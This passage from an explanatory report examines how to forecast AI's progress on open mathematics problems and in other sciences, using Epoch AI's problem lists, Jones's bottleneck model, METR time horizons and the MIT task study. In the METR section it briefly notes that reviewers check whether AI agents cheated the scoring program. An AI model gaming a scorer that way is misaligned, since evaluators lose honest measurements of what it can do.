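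A list that outsiders fix in advance avoids this problem. Epoch AI's main attempt at such a list is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 questions from working mathematicians. *About FrontierMath* says each must have resisted serious attempts to solve it. A board of three mathematicians, Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik, sorts the questions into four levels of importance. Problems at the lowest level are at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on each. A solution to a problem at the highest level would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

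Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed answers, so Epoch AI can test a model on the whole list without anyone reading a proof. It gives the model four runs at each problem, with up to one million output tokens per run. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, those tokens cost at most $200 per problem.

The list includes only problems whose answers a program can verify. A program can check that a particular object has the required properties, but it usually can't check an argument that no such object exists. The list therefore favours problems that ask for a construction, especially in combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI admits that AI may be unusually good at these. A high score would be weak evidence that AI can prove general theorems, and weaker still that it can make discoveries in chemistry or biology, where no program can confirm a new result.

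In July, Epoch AI counted three problems solved by AI, or 6 percent of the list. Later counts depend on who gets the credit. On 11 August, Epoch AI marked a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, an algebraic object, as solved by humans, because the mathematicians who solved it with AI could not separate their own ideas from the model's. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, although three people had worked on it with Claude. This matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half of their places.

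In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions that people directed but probably would not have found without AI. It moved several problems into the new category and suggested that anyone who needs only two categories should count them as AI solutions. The number of problems counted as solved by AI can therefore rise even when no new problems have been solved.

The list has also changed. The first problem that AI solved, in March 2026, came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had tried and failed to solve it several times since 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that he planned to publish the solution. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because Epoch no longer considered it important enough. It removed two others the same day because their verifiers might miss correct answers. Removing problems after seeing how AI does on them can bias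 the success rate in either direction. But Epoch AI records each change and the reason for it, so a forecaster can recalculate the rate for any version of the list.

The budget is harder to hold constant. Epoch AI's headline count includes problems that anyone solves with AI. The Hadamard matrix, for example, came from a team that included an Anthropic researcher, and no cost was published. A rise in that count could come from a better model, more spending or more people trying. Epoch AI's own runs, at about $200 per problem, come closer to isolating the model's effect, but they can't show what the same model would solve for $20,000.

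## Whether one turning point could hold for every science

In 2026 the pace of discovery changed most clearly in mathematics and software security. If AI has passed a threshold in mathematics, the other sciences may soon follow, or the slower parts of their work may hold them back for years.

### Proofs, proteins and mice

The most obvious difference between mathematics and most other sciences is how easy it is to check an answer. A computer can check a proof, but Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that to test a prediction about what a protein does, researchers have to make the protein in a laboratory and try it in a living system. Easy checking also lets developers train the next model on huge numbers of problems with reliably checked answers, so a field without it gets weaker models as well as slower confirmation.

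An experiment can also take a long time even when its result is easy to read. Anyone can tell whether a mouse is alive, but a study of whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes about as long as the mice live.

Someone also has to state the problem. An Erdős problem specifies exactly what would count as a solution. Much of theoretical physics is vaguer and, according to Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, depends less on searching for formal proofs than on physical intuition and choosing the right approximations. *Claude-shaped science*, by the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026), describes a toolkit for exact calculations that Claude used to find connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

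These difficulties don't always occur together. Drug developers know what they are looking for but may wait years for trial results, whereas a theoretical physicist may need no experiment and still not know which question to ask. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 mostly had none of the three difficulties, so they are weak evidence about fields that have even one.

### Jones's bottleneck model

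The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how slow steps limit a whole field. In his model, research towards any goal, such as a cancer drug or faster software, consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. The machines include AI, microscopes, telescopes and centrifuges. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

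The rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of the output at each task:

Rate of progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

Here *r* is the output on one task, and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, the formula would be an ordinary average, and excellent work on one task could make up for poor work on another. Jones assumes that θ is negative, which gives the weakest tasks the most influence. At θ = −1, the formula is the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks start at 1 and AI raises one to 100, the ordinary average rises to 50.5 but the harmonic mean rises only to 1.98.

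The same figure comes from Amdahl's law, the arithmetic from computer science behind Brown's case for a gradual takeoff. A 100-day project split evenly between analysis and experiments would take 50.5 days if AI made the analysis a hundred times faster. That is 1.98 times as fast, and even instant analysis would only double the project's speed.

A laboratory in Jones's model does somewhat better, because it can move money to experiments, the slower half of the work. If analysis and experiments originally cost the same, it would now put about 91 percent of its budget into experiments, and progress would be 3.3 times as fast, with a limit of four times. The laboratory gets this gain only if spending more speeds up the experiments. It can hire technicians and run more experiments at once, but a bigger budget doesn't make cells divide faster.

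Jones uses the model to estimate how much extra intelligence would speed up progress. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on inputs other than labour. If all of these inputs became infinitely productive but people kept their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1. If AI could improve only half of them, because the rest were buildings, materials and laboratory equipment, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

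Having machines take over human tasks makes much more difference. The table gives the upper limit on the speed-up when machines are infinitely good at every task they do, again with θ = −1 and a third of spending going to machines at the start.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
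| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI has taken over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By Jones's calculation, even that would not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks had to be done away from a computer.

The table is also consistent with something like a turning point. Most of the possible gain comes from the last few tasks AI takes over, so a field could speed up modestly for years and then very quickly. But the date would depend on when AI took over that field's slowest tasks. Jones expects enormous gains to be possible in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks involve only thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

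All of this depends on θ, which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields in earlier work that Jones cites. It was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. However, that study compared teams with different people, not different machines, so applying the result to AI requires a further assumption. Jones also offers a historical example. A computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

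The gains may also fade as discoveries get harder to make, and Jones thinks the evidence on economic growth and computer chips supports this. Progress toward a goal that needs several sciences would depend largely on the slowest of them. To live much longer, for example, people would need advances against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions.

### Estimates for particular fields

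In November 2026, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* quantified the differences between fields in a study of 207,049 research sessions with the company's models. The report, whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, also contains an economic model of how much more research the same budget could produce.

If current AI were widely adopted, output would be 1.96 times as high in computing and 2.02 times in statistics, but 1.41 times in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). If AI could do everything except physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in computing, mathematics and statistics. In biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work, it would rise three- to fourfold.

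The laboratory figure is close to the results of the simpler formulas. If 40 percent of a project stays at its old speed and the rest becomes instant, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 2.5 times. In Jones's 2025 model with θ = −1, a laboratory that could shift its budget freely would reach 6.25 times. The Anthropic model leaves out hypothesis quality and some spending on equipment and materials, so the real gain could be smaller or larger. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), Anthropic presents the results as scenarios, not forecasts.

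Records of how people used Claude fit the model better than any forecast could. Gathering data takes up 28.6 percent of research time but accounted for only about 12 percent of sessions. Computer scientists make up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers, but computer science accounted for 32.7 percent of sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. Another language model sorted the sessions into categories. In a test on invented transcripts, it identified the right task only 69 percent of the time, though it did better on broad fields.

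### More ideas than experiments

Scientists already notice the bottleneck in their work moving. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research.

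Someone who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week does the same work about 1.2 times as fast. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking what the AI produced, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter.

About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, so some of the extra work may be less ambitious than the work it replaced.

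A laboratory's queue of untested ideas can grow without discovery slowing. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number of ideas from ten to 100 a month, the backlog grows by 90 a month while the laboratory works as fast as before. It may even discover more if someone can tell which ten to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the most pressing question for science funders, because AI agents may soon produce so many.

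### An enzyme system without a function

Anthropic's best-known result in biology shows how far the search can get ahead of the experiments. In September 2026, the company had about 950 Claude agents search a huge DNA database. In 21 hours they found an enzyme system with repeated sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that researchers adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the finding as an early result from a new laboratory and says that its scientists gave only high-level direction.

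*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported, six days after the announcement, that nobody at the company knew what the enzyme system did. Its function was still unknown in early October. The agents' search took roughly 20,000 hours of work, or more than two years for a single agent running without a break. Running more agents in parallel could have shortened the search further, but finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory work that extra agents can't do.

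The 21 hours may also leave out earlier human work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

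It is hard to say what a forecaster should count here. The system was not on any list of open problems before the agents found it, so it can't raise the share of listed problems that AI has solved. Most people will date the discovery to September 2026 if a chemist later shows that the system edits genes, but few will remember it if it turns out to do nothing useful. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, would settle the question on the day it passed the proof checker.

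### How laboratories could catch up

Others expect these limits to loosen. Sam Rodriques, head of the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, predicts that AI will "massively accelerate the pace of science". FutureHouse's system Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and a similar Google system did in hours what would typically take a research team weeks or months. But that work was reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data, and Blekhman argues that approvals, hiring and peer review will remain slow.

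Automation could speed up the experiments themselves. Adaptyv, which tests protein designs, has replaced much of the manual pipetting in its laboratory with machines. It says they run the same experiments many times faster and more cheaply. AI agents can send it designs directly over the internet, so a model can propose a protein, get a measurement and try again without waiting for a person to set up each test, much as it does with Lean.

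James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, is more cautious about physical ones. He told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Adaptyv's tests are well suited to machines because they all measure the same thing, whether a protein sticks to its target.

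AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed for each success. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that two Claude models had designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 percent of the individual designs worked, depending on the set-up. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports a total of 354 successes from 1,320 designs and puts the field's usual success rate at 10 to 15 percent. At that rate, 354 successes would have taken about 2,400 to 3,500 designs.

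The comparison is loose because some targets are much easier than others, but it shows how computing can partly replace laboratory work. Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing per target. If more computing keeps raising the success rate, progress in parts of biology could also follow a gradual curve, one that depends on both computing and laboratory budgets. But binding to a target is only an early step towards a drug, and nobody has yet shown that similar spending would improve the odds in a clinical trial.

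Simulation might replace some experiments. In September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that in just under four weeks, Claude had made more than 30 models for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times as fast. But a faster simulation can replace an experiment only if its predictions are accurate enough to trust, and Hall reports that the data needed to train such models is hard to get.

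Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on Google's AI co-scientist team, told R&D World that the constraint is starting to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. If she is right, the new bottleneck is a thinking task that AI should be able to help with. Many scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said instead that the constraint had moved towards physical work, though both could be true in different laboratories.

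Jones's model can accommodate robots that run experiments, simulations that replace them and better choices of experiment that make some unnecessary, because each would reduce the share of the work that people have to do by hand. Nobody has measured how large a share each could remove across a whole field.

In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98 percent of surveyed users of an academic ChatGPT plan expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though even a 10 percent improvement would fulfil that prediction. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic asked 528 researchers, mostly in the life and health sciences, about a more definite outcome. About 40 percent thought AI would carry out entire research projects by itself by 2030 and about 64 percent by 2035, while 16 percent thought it never would.

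### Mathematics long before the rest

Before the results of 2026, Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, expected mathematics to be an exception. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he argues that for several years AI may be far better than people at mathematics but still worse at most office jobs. He defines "far better" as being able to settle within a couple of hours any question a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years.

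His main reason is that checking is easy. Researchers needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI for board games and video games, where a computer can determine who won. He thinks mathematics needs two further things, and both looked achievable. One is a way to generate enough varied problems of gradually increasing difficulty. The other is reliable translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language like Lean, so that a computer can check proofs that no person could have written.

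AI can't get such training from work with vague goals or slow results. It would still improve at this work, partly because skills carry over from mathematics and programming. Where that was too slow, companies would have to collect expensive feedback from the real world, which Hilton thinks could easily take two to five years or more. Experimental sciences would speed up noticeably but not dramatically, because a lack of proofs rarely holds them back.

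He predicted that superhuman mathematics would take four to eight years, which now looks too slow. AI has solved problems much harder than his standard requires, including one that had been open for 167 years. It hasn't yet fully met the standard, because the Riemann proof took about six weeks and expert guidance, and OpenAI's October model left most of its 4,000 problems unsolved. The gap he predicted between mathematics and the other sciences has appeared, though it may not last as long as he expected.

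Hilton deliberately left out recursive self-improvement, which one reply to his post argued was a major omission. AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check could probably take over much of the programming in AI research, and automating all of that engineering might make AI progress about three times as fast. If the whole lag of two to five years shrank by the same factor, it would last eight to 20 months. But part of the lag is time spent waiting for real-world results, which faster AI research wouldn't shorten.

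Another commenter suggested that cheap mathematics might change how engineers work. Some industries may build and test prototypes only because calculating the answer would take a mathematician years. If AI could do the calculation, an engineer might go through dozens of designs a day for $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on each one. A third commenter replied by rewriting the passage with protein structure prediction in place of mathematics. AI has largely solved that problem, but biologists still have to make and test the proteins.

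A sudden change in mathematics is therefore poor evidence of a single turning point across all of science. Even if every field changed suddenly, science as a whole might still change gradually. Suppose science consisted of ten fields of equal size, and each year AI solved half of the open problems in a different field within a few weeks. Researchers in each field would remember a turning point, but the share of problems solved across all ten would rise by five percentage points a year for a decade.

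The argument fits the gradual account better, since Hilton expects even mathematics to advance quickly but fairly continuously, with occasional breakthroughs and slowdowns. But it conflicts with Depue's claim that fields will advance in the order in which people pay for inference compute. If Hilton is right, heavy spending in a field where answers are hard to check will produce much less progress than the same spending in mathematics, until developers have built up enough feedback to train better models for that field.

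## How forecasters would locate a 50 percent crossing point

If each science speeds up at a different time, a forecaster has to date the halfway point separately for each one. Even within mathematics, the date depends on which set of problems the forecaster uses. GPT-6 Astra has already passed the halfway point on First Proof's third batch, solving seven of the ten problems. But a pre-release version of the model solved only two of Epoch AI's 68 open Erdős problems.

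### Four choices to make first

Most of the gap between those two scores comes from the choice of problems. First Proof used problems that somebody had already solved in a few pages, while Thomas Bloom picked the Erdős problems because they were important, difficult and still open. A forecaster who asks only about "open problems in mathematics" could defend almost any date for the 50 percent crossing.

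Forecasters also have to fix the budget per problem. With one attempt per problem and a limit of $300, Astra solved 3 percent of the Erdős list. After Epoch AI had spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts, the share was 7 percent. By late October, people and AI systems working without a set budget had solved 25 percent.

The 25 percent includes solutions by people, so the forecaster must decide what counts as solved by AI. *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's January 2026 announcement of its list of open problems, described several doubtful cases before any had come up. An older result might turn out to contain most of the solution. An AI might suggest a search program that a company then runs on a supercomputer for a month, which would take less mathematical insight than the problem seemed to need. Epoch AI wanted to avoid changing its standards later, but by September it needed a new label for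 joint work by people and AI.

Finally, problems may join or leave the set. Bloom's full database of Erdős problems was 47 percent solved in September, counting everything mathematicians had ever solved. At the previous year's pace of solutions, it would pass 50 percent in about two and a half months if Bloom added no problems, but in nearly four months if he kept adding them at the same rate. Epoch AI originally planned to remove each problem from its list once somebody solved it, which would have kept the share solved at zero.

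A forecaster could settle all four choices by asking when AI will have solved 25 of the 50 problems that were on Epoch AI's list on 31 July 2026, for at most $10,000 of inference per problem. The count would include joint solutions and ignore later additions to the list and removals from it. Changing any one of these conditions could move the answer by years.

### METR's time horizon

METR produces the best-known 50 percent measure in AI. It estimates how difficult a task can be before a given model fails half the time, and measures difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. This differs from estimating the date when AI solves half of a fixed list of tasks.

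METR first pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For the remaining tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on times recorded while checking the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

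Chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(log₁₀ *h* − log₁₀ *T*)))

Here *T* is the time a task takes people, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *T* equals *h*, the expression in the brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and is not necessarily 50 percent on each. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

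Human testers start each task without background knowledge of the project, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its measured human times are probably longer than experts would need for familiar work.

METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gave results for public models and added tasks that take people much longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on each task would be expensive and slow.

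The update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers to use, and that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close to an acceptable test design, whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short. A horizon of a week on software tasks therefore does not show how well AI can choose a research direction.

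### How firm the horizon is

The rate of growth is much more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

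If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 error in the horizon shifts the estimated date of a crossing by only about four months.

Small choices in the analysis now matter more because recent models succeed at most of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The correction probably explains why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 hours in February to about 12 in March. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates, as METR (2026) noted when it enlarged the set in January.

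Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, and difficulty rose steadily above that range. A model improving at a constant pace would therefore seem to jump from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, then take far longer to get from 30 minutes to five hours.

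In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the horizon describes real work badly. He compared it with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the task length implied by METR's trend was 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. Faisal gives these figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam converted scores on another index to get his METR values, which may account for some of the gap. His critics also say that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would limit any model's success rate. METR doesn't claim that its tasks represent ordinary jobs, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic test scores it.

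The method is hard to apply to open problems, because nobody knows how long an unsolved problem takes to solve. Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed its first 14 problems to guess how long the best-placed person would need for an even chance of success. The shortest answer was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, and the mathematicians generally warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

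### Crashing waves and rising tides

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) announced a study that disputes the idea that AI abilities arrive in surges. The researchers call a surge a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding. They contrast this with a "rising tide", in which success improves slowly on short and long tasks together.

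Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started with the US Department of Labor's descriptions of what workers do. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. They made 12,078 specific examples from 6,648 of these tasks, and five of 41 models answered each example. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale. A score of seven or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

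Longer tasks were only slightly harder. When a task took people ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fell by 0.27, which would lower a 60 percent success rate to 53.4 percent. Mertens and colleagues found a drop of 1.08 in METR's original data, which would lower the same rate to 34 percent. The table applies these two slopes to METR's formula.

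| Task length relative to the 50 percent horizon | Success rate, METR's tasks | Success rate, MIT's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 90% | 63% |
| One tenth | 75% | 57% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 25% | 43% |
| One hundred times | 10% | 37% |

Mertens and colleagues at MIT found that the horizon, the task length at which models reach a given success rate, doubles every 2.7 months, surprisingly close to METR's 3.6. But MIT's curve is so flat that even a small improvement in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. A rise of five percentage points from 50 percent multiplies MIT's horizon by about 5.5 and METR's by only about 1.5. Over a year, AI's success rate on a task it now completes half the time would rise to about 59 percent at MIT's pace and 75 percent at METR's. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself.

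Even the steeper curve rises over years, not in a sudden step. The success rate on tasks of a given length takes about two and a half years to climb from 20 to 80 percent on METR's figures, and nearly eight on MIT's.

In the study by Mertens and colleagues, whether AI has passed the 50 percent mark depends on the standard for success. Across all models, 60 percent of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7 percent were at least as good as an average worker's and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 on the lowest standard and 78 to 91 percent on the highest. They regard these as fast scenarios because growth in computing may slow.

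Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so each generation raised the whole curve. Bigger models outperformed smaller ones released at the same time mainly on short tasks. The slope was also flat in most fields. On tasks from the life, physical and social sciences, models succeeded 55 percent of the time and the slope was 0.24.

Mertens and colleagues tested several possible reasons why MIT's curve is flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope. Errors in the reported task times could flatten MIT's curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole gap. Inconsistent ratings could also have flattened the curve somewhat. The researchers think the most likely reason is the kind of work, since METR's software tasks mostly have definite right answers.

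Open problems in mathematics resemble METR's tasks more than MIT's, because one wrong step can ruin a proof and nobody accepts a proof that is only minimally sufficient. Much of the writing and planning in other sciences is closer to MIT's tasks. But MIT's models had to answer a single self-contained prompt in at most 700 words, without opening files or running experiments, and the data end in the third quarter of 2025. The study is good evidence against sudden surges in AI's ability to do office work up to that date, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will suddenly start making discoveries.

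### Turning a whole curve into one number

Someone forecasting progress on open problems usually has a curve of score against spending, not a list of how long the problems take humans. A 50 percent crossing on that curve can mean two things, each matching a summary in METR's July 2026 note. One is the date when the score at a fixed budget reaches one half. The other is the budget needed to score one half, which can be compared between models.

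Testing a model on a fixed budget is easy, but it doesn't show what the model could do with more money. Measuring the spending needed to reach a fixed score avoids that problem, but produces no result for a model that can't reach the score at any price. Many developers instead report the score at which more spending stops helping, which works only if there is such a point.

Evaluators can also report how much the score rises with spending. If each doubling of spending adds the same number of percentage points, one slope describes the whole curve. If each doubling multiplies the score by a constant factor, the useful number is the elasticity, the percentage rise in score for each 1 percent rise in spending. To locate a crossing from either number, the forecaster also needs the score at one level of spending. Someone who can put a dollar value on each solution could instead find the budget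 that maximizes value minus cost.

Outsiders can more easily understand measures that compare AI with people, such as METR's time horizon, the budget at which a person would make the same progress, and the money saved by using AI. Some of these measures stop working when AI beats people at every budget, but the ratio of human to AI costs for the same result still works if somebody can estimate both. The human cost is unknown for problems nobody has solved.

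A 50 percent crossing point may exist only because a test limits how many tokens models can use. METR cites an AISI test that limited models to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

The crossing point also depends on whether every problem gets the same budget or money can move between problems. Suppose half the problems on a list cost $100 each to solve and the other half cost $10,000 each. A fixed budget of $5,050 per problem solves half the list. If the developer stops work on each $100 problem once the model solves it and moves the savings to the others, the same total solves the whole list. A forecaster who reads "an average of $5,050 per problem" therefore needs to know whether money could move between problems.

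Taking a one-day score from a week-long run can distort the curve. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so its score after one day may be lower. METR recommends telling both people and AI their budget and how they will be scored.

### A worked example with dates

With a fixed list and budget, a forecaster can use the bell-curve formula for solving costs to turn today's score into a date. The dates below are illustrative and show how the calculation works and how much it depends on its inputs.

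OpenAI's October 2026 release fully solved about 6 percent of the 4,000 problems on its list. If the costs of solving the problems follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 6 percent lies about 1.55 standard deviations below the median. If one standard deviation is a tenfold difference in cost, the effective budget must grow about 36-fold for the model to solve half the list. The effective budget grows when developers spend more on each problem or when better models make each problem cheaper to solve.

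If effective budgets grow tenfold a year from 6 October 2026, the crossing comes after 0.8 years (July 2027) for a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude, 1.6 years (April 2028) for a spread of 1, and 3.1 years (November 2029) for a spread of 2.

The same calculation works for Epoch AI's list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose answers a computer program can check. Epoch AI counted three problems solved by AI in July, and its change log adds the Hadamard matrix in August. Epoch AI removed one problem in September, leaving 49. At least four of the 49 are therefore solved, or 8 percent, about 1.4 spreads below the middle. Counting the Mathieu group problem, which people and AI solved together, would raise the share to 10 percent.

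Tenfold growth is only a round number. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates growth in computing capacity for AI agents up to mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects that growth to slow. If budgets per problem grew 4.6-fold a year and models stayed the same, the crossing would come later than with tenfold growth. If algorithmic progress also cut the computing needed for each problem about 12-fold every year, effective budgets would grow about 55-fold a year.

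| List and share solved | Yearly growth in effective budget | Spread of 0.5 orders | Spread of 1 order | Spread of 2 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October list, 6% | 4.6-fold | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| OpenAI's October list, 6% | 10-fold | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| OpenAI's October list, 6% | 55-fold | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI's list, 8% | 4.6-fold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
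| Epoch AI's list, 8% | 10-fold | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI's list, 8% | 55-fold | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |

The choice of list makes little difference here, but the choice of spread changes the waiting time by a factor of four. Toby Ord's rule of thumb for benchmarks implies a spread of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and the First Proof results imply about 2.5. With tenfold growth, OpenAI's list would cross the 50 percent point in August 2028 using the smaller spread and in August 2030 using the larger one. Running one model on the same list at several budgets would narrow this range more than another year of announcements would.

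The 4.6-fold rate may be too high for any one list of problems, because it describes total capacity and much of the new capacity will go to coding and other commercial work. Developers could also spread the capacity over more problems instead of spending more on each. But one company could decide at any time to spend 100 times as much on a single list, as OpenAI showed with Navier–Stokes.

A count of four is also so small that, if Epoch AI's list is a random sample of problems of its kind, the true share that AI can solve could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent. With a spread of two orders of magnitude and tenfold annual growth, the wait for the 50 percent crossing would be between 1.7 and 4 years. Epoch AI's count also includes solutions that outsiders reached on any budget, but the formula assumes the same budget for every problem.

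Problems that AI can't solve at any price delay the crossing further. On OpenAI's list, with a spread of two orders of magnitude and tenfold growth, the crossing would move from November 2029 to April 2031 if 40 percent of the problems were unsolvable.

In a laboratory science, the budget would have to include experiments. If effective budgets for experiments grew by 10 percent a year, going from 6 to 50 percent with a spread of one order of magnitude would take about 38 years. Nobody has measured the spread for such a field, so this is not a forecast for biology or chemistry, but it shows why tenfold growth in computing may have little effect on when those fields reach 50 percent.

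### Moving the inflection point by changing the axis

One advantage of the 50 percent crossing over the inflection point is that it marks half of the list on any axis, whereas the place where the curve starts to flatten depends on the axis.

Suppose the median solving cost is $1 million, so the model solves half of the problems at that budget. The bell-curve formula is steepest there when budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary dollar axis, it is steepest at a smaller budget, the median multiplied by exp(−(2.3*s*)²), where *s* is the spread in orders of magnitude.

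| Spread of solving costs | Inflection point, logarithmic axis | Inflection point, ordinary axis | Share solved at the ordinary-axis inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | $1 million | $266,000 | 12% |
| 1 order | $1 million | $5,000 | 1% |
| 2 orders | $1 million | under 1 cent | under 0.001% |

The two points differ because equal steps on a logarithmic axis cost more and more dollars.

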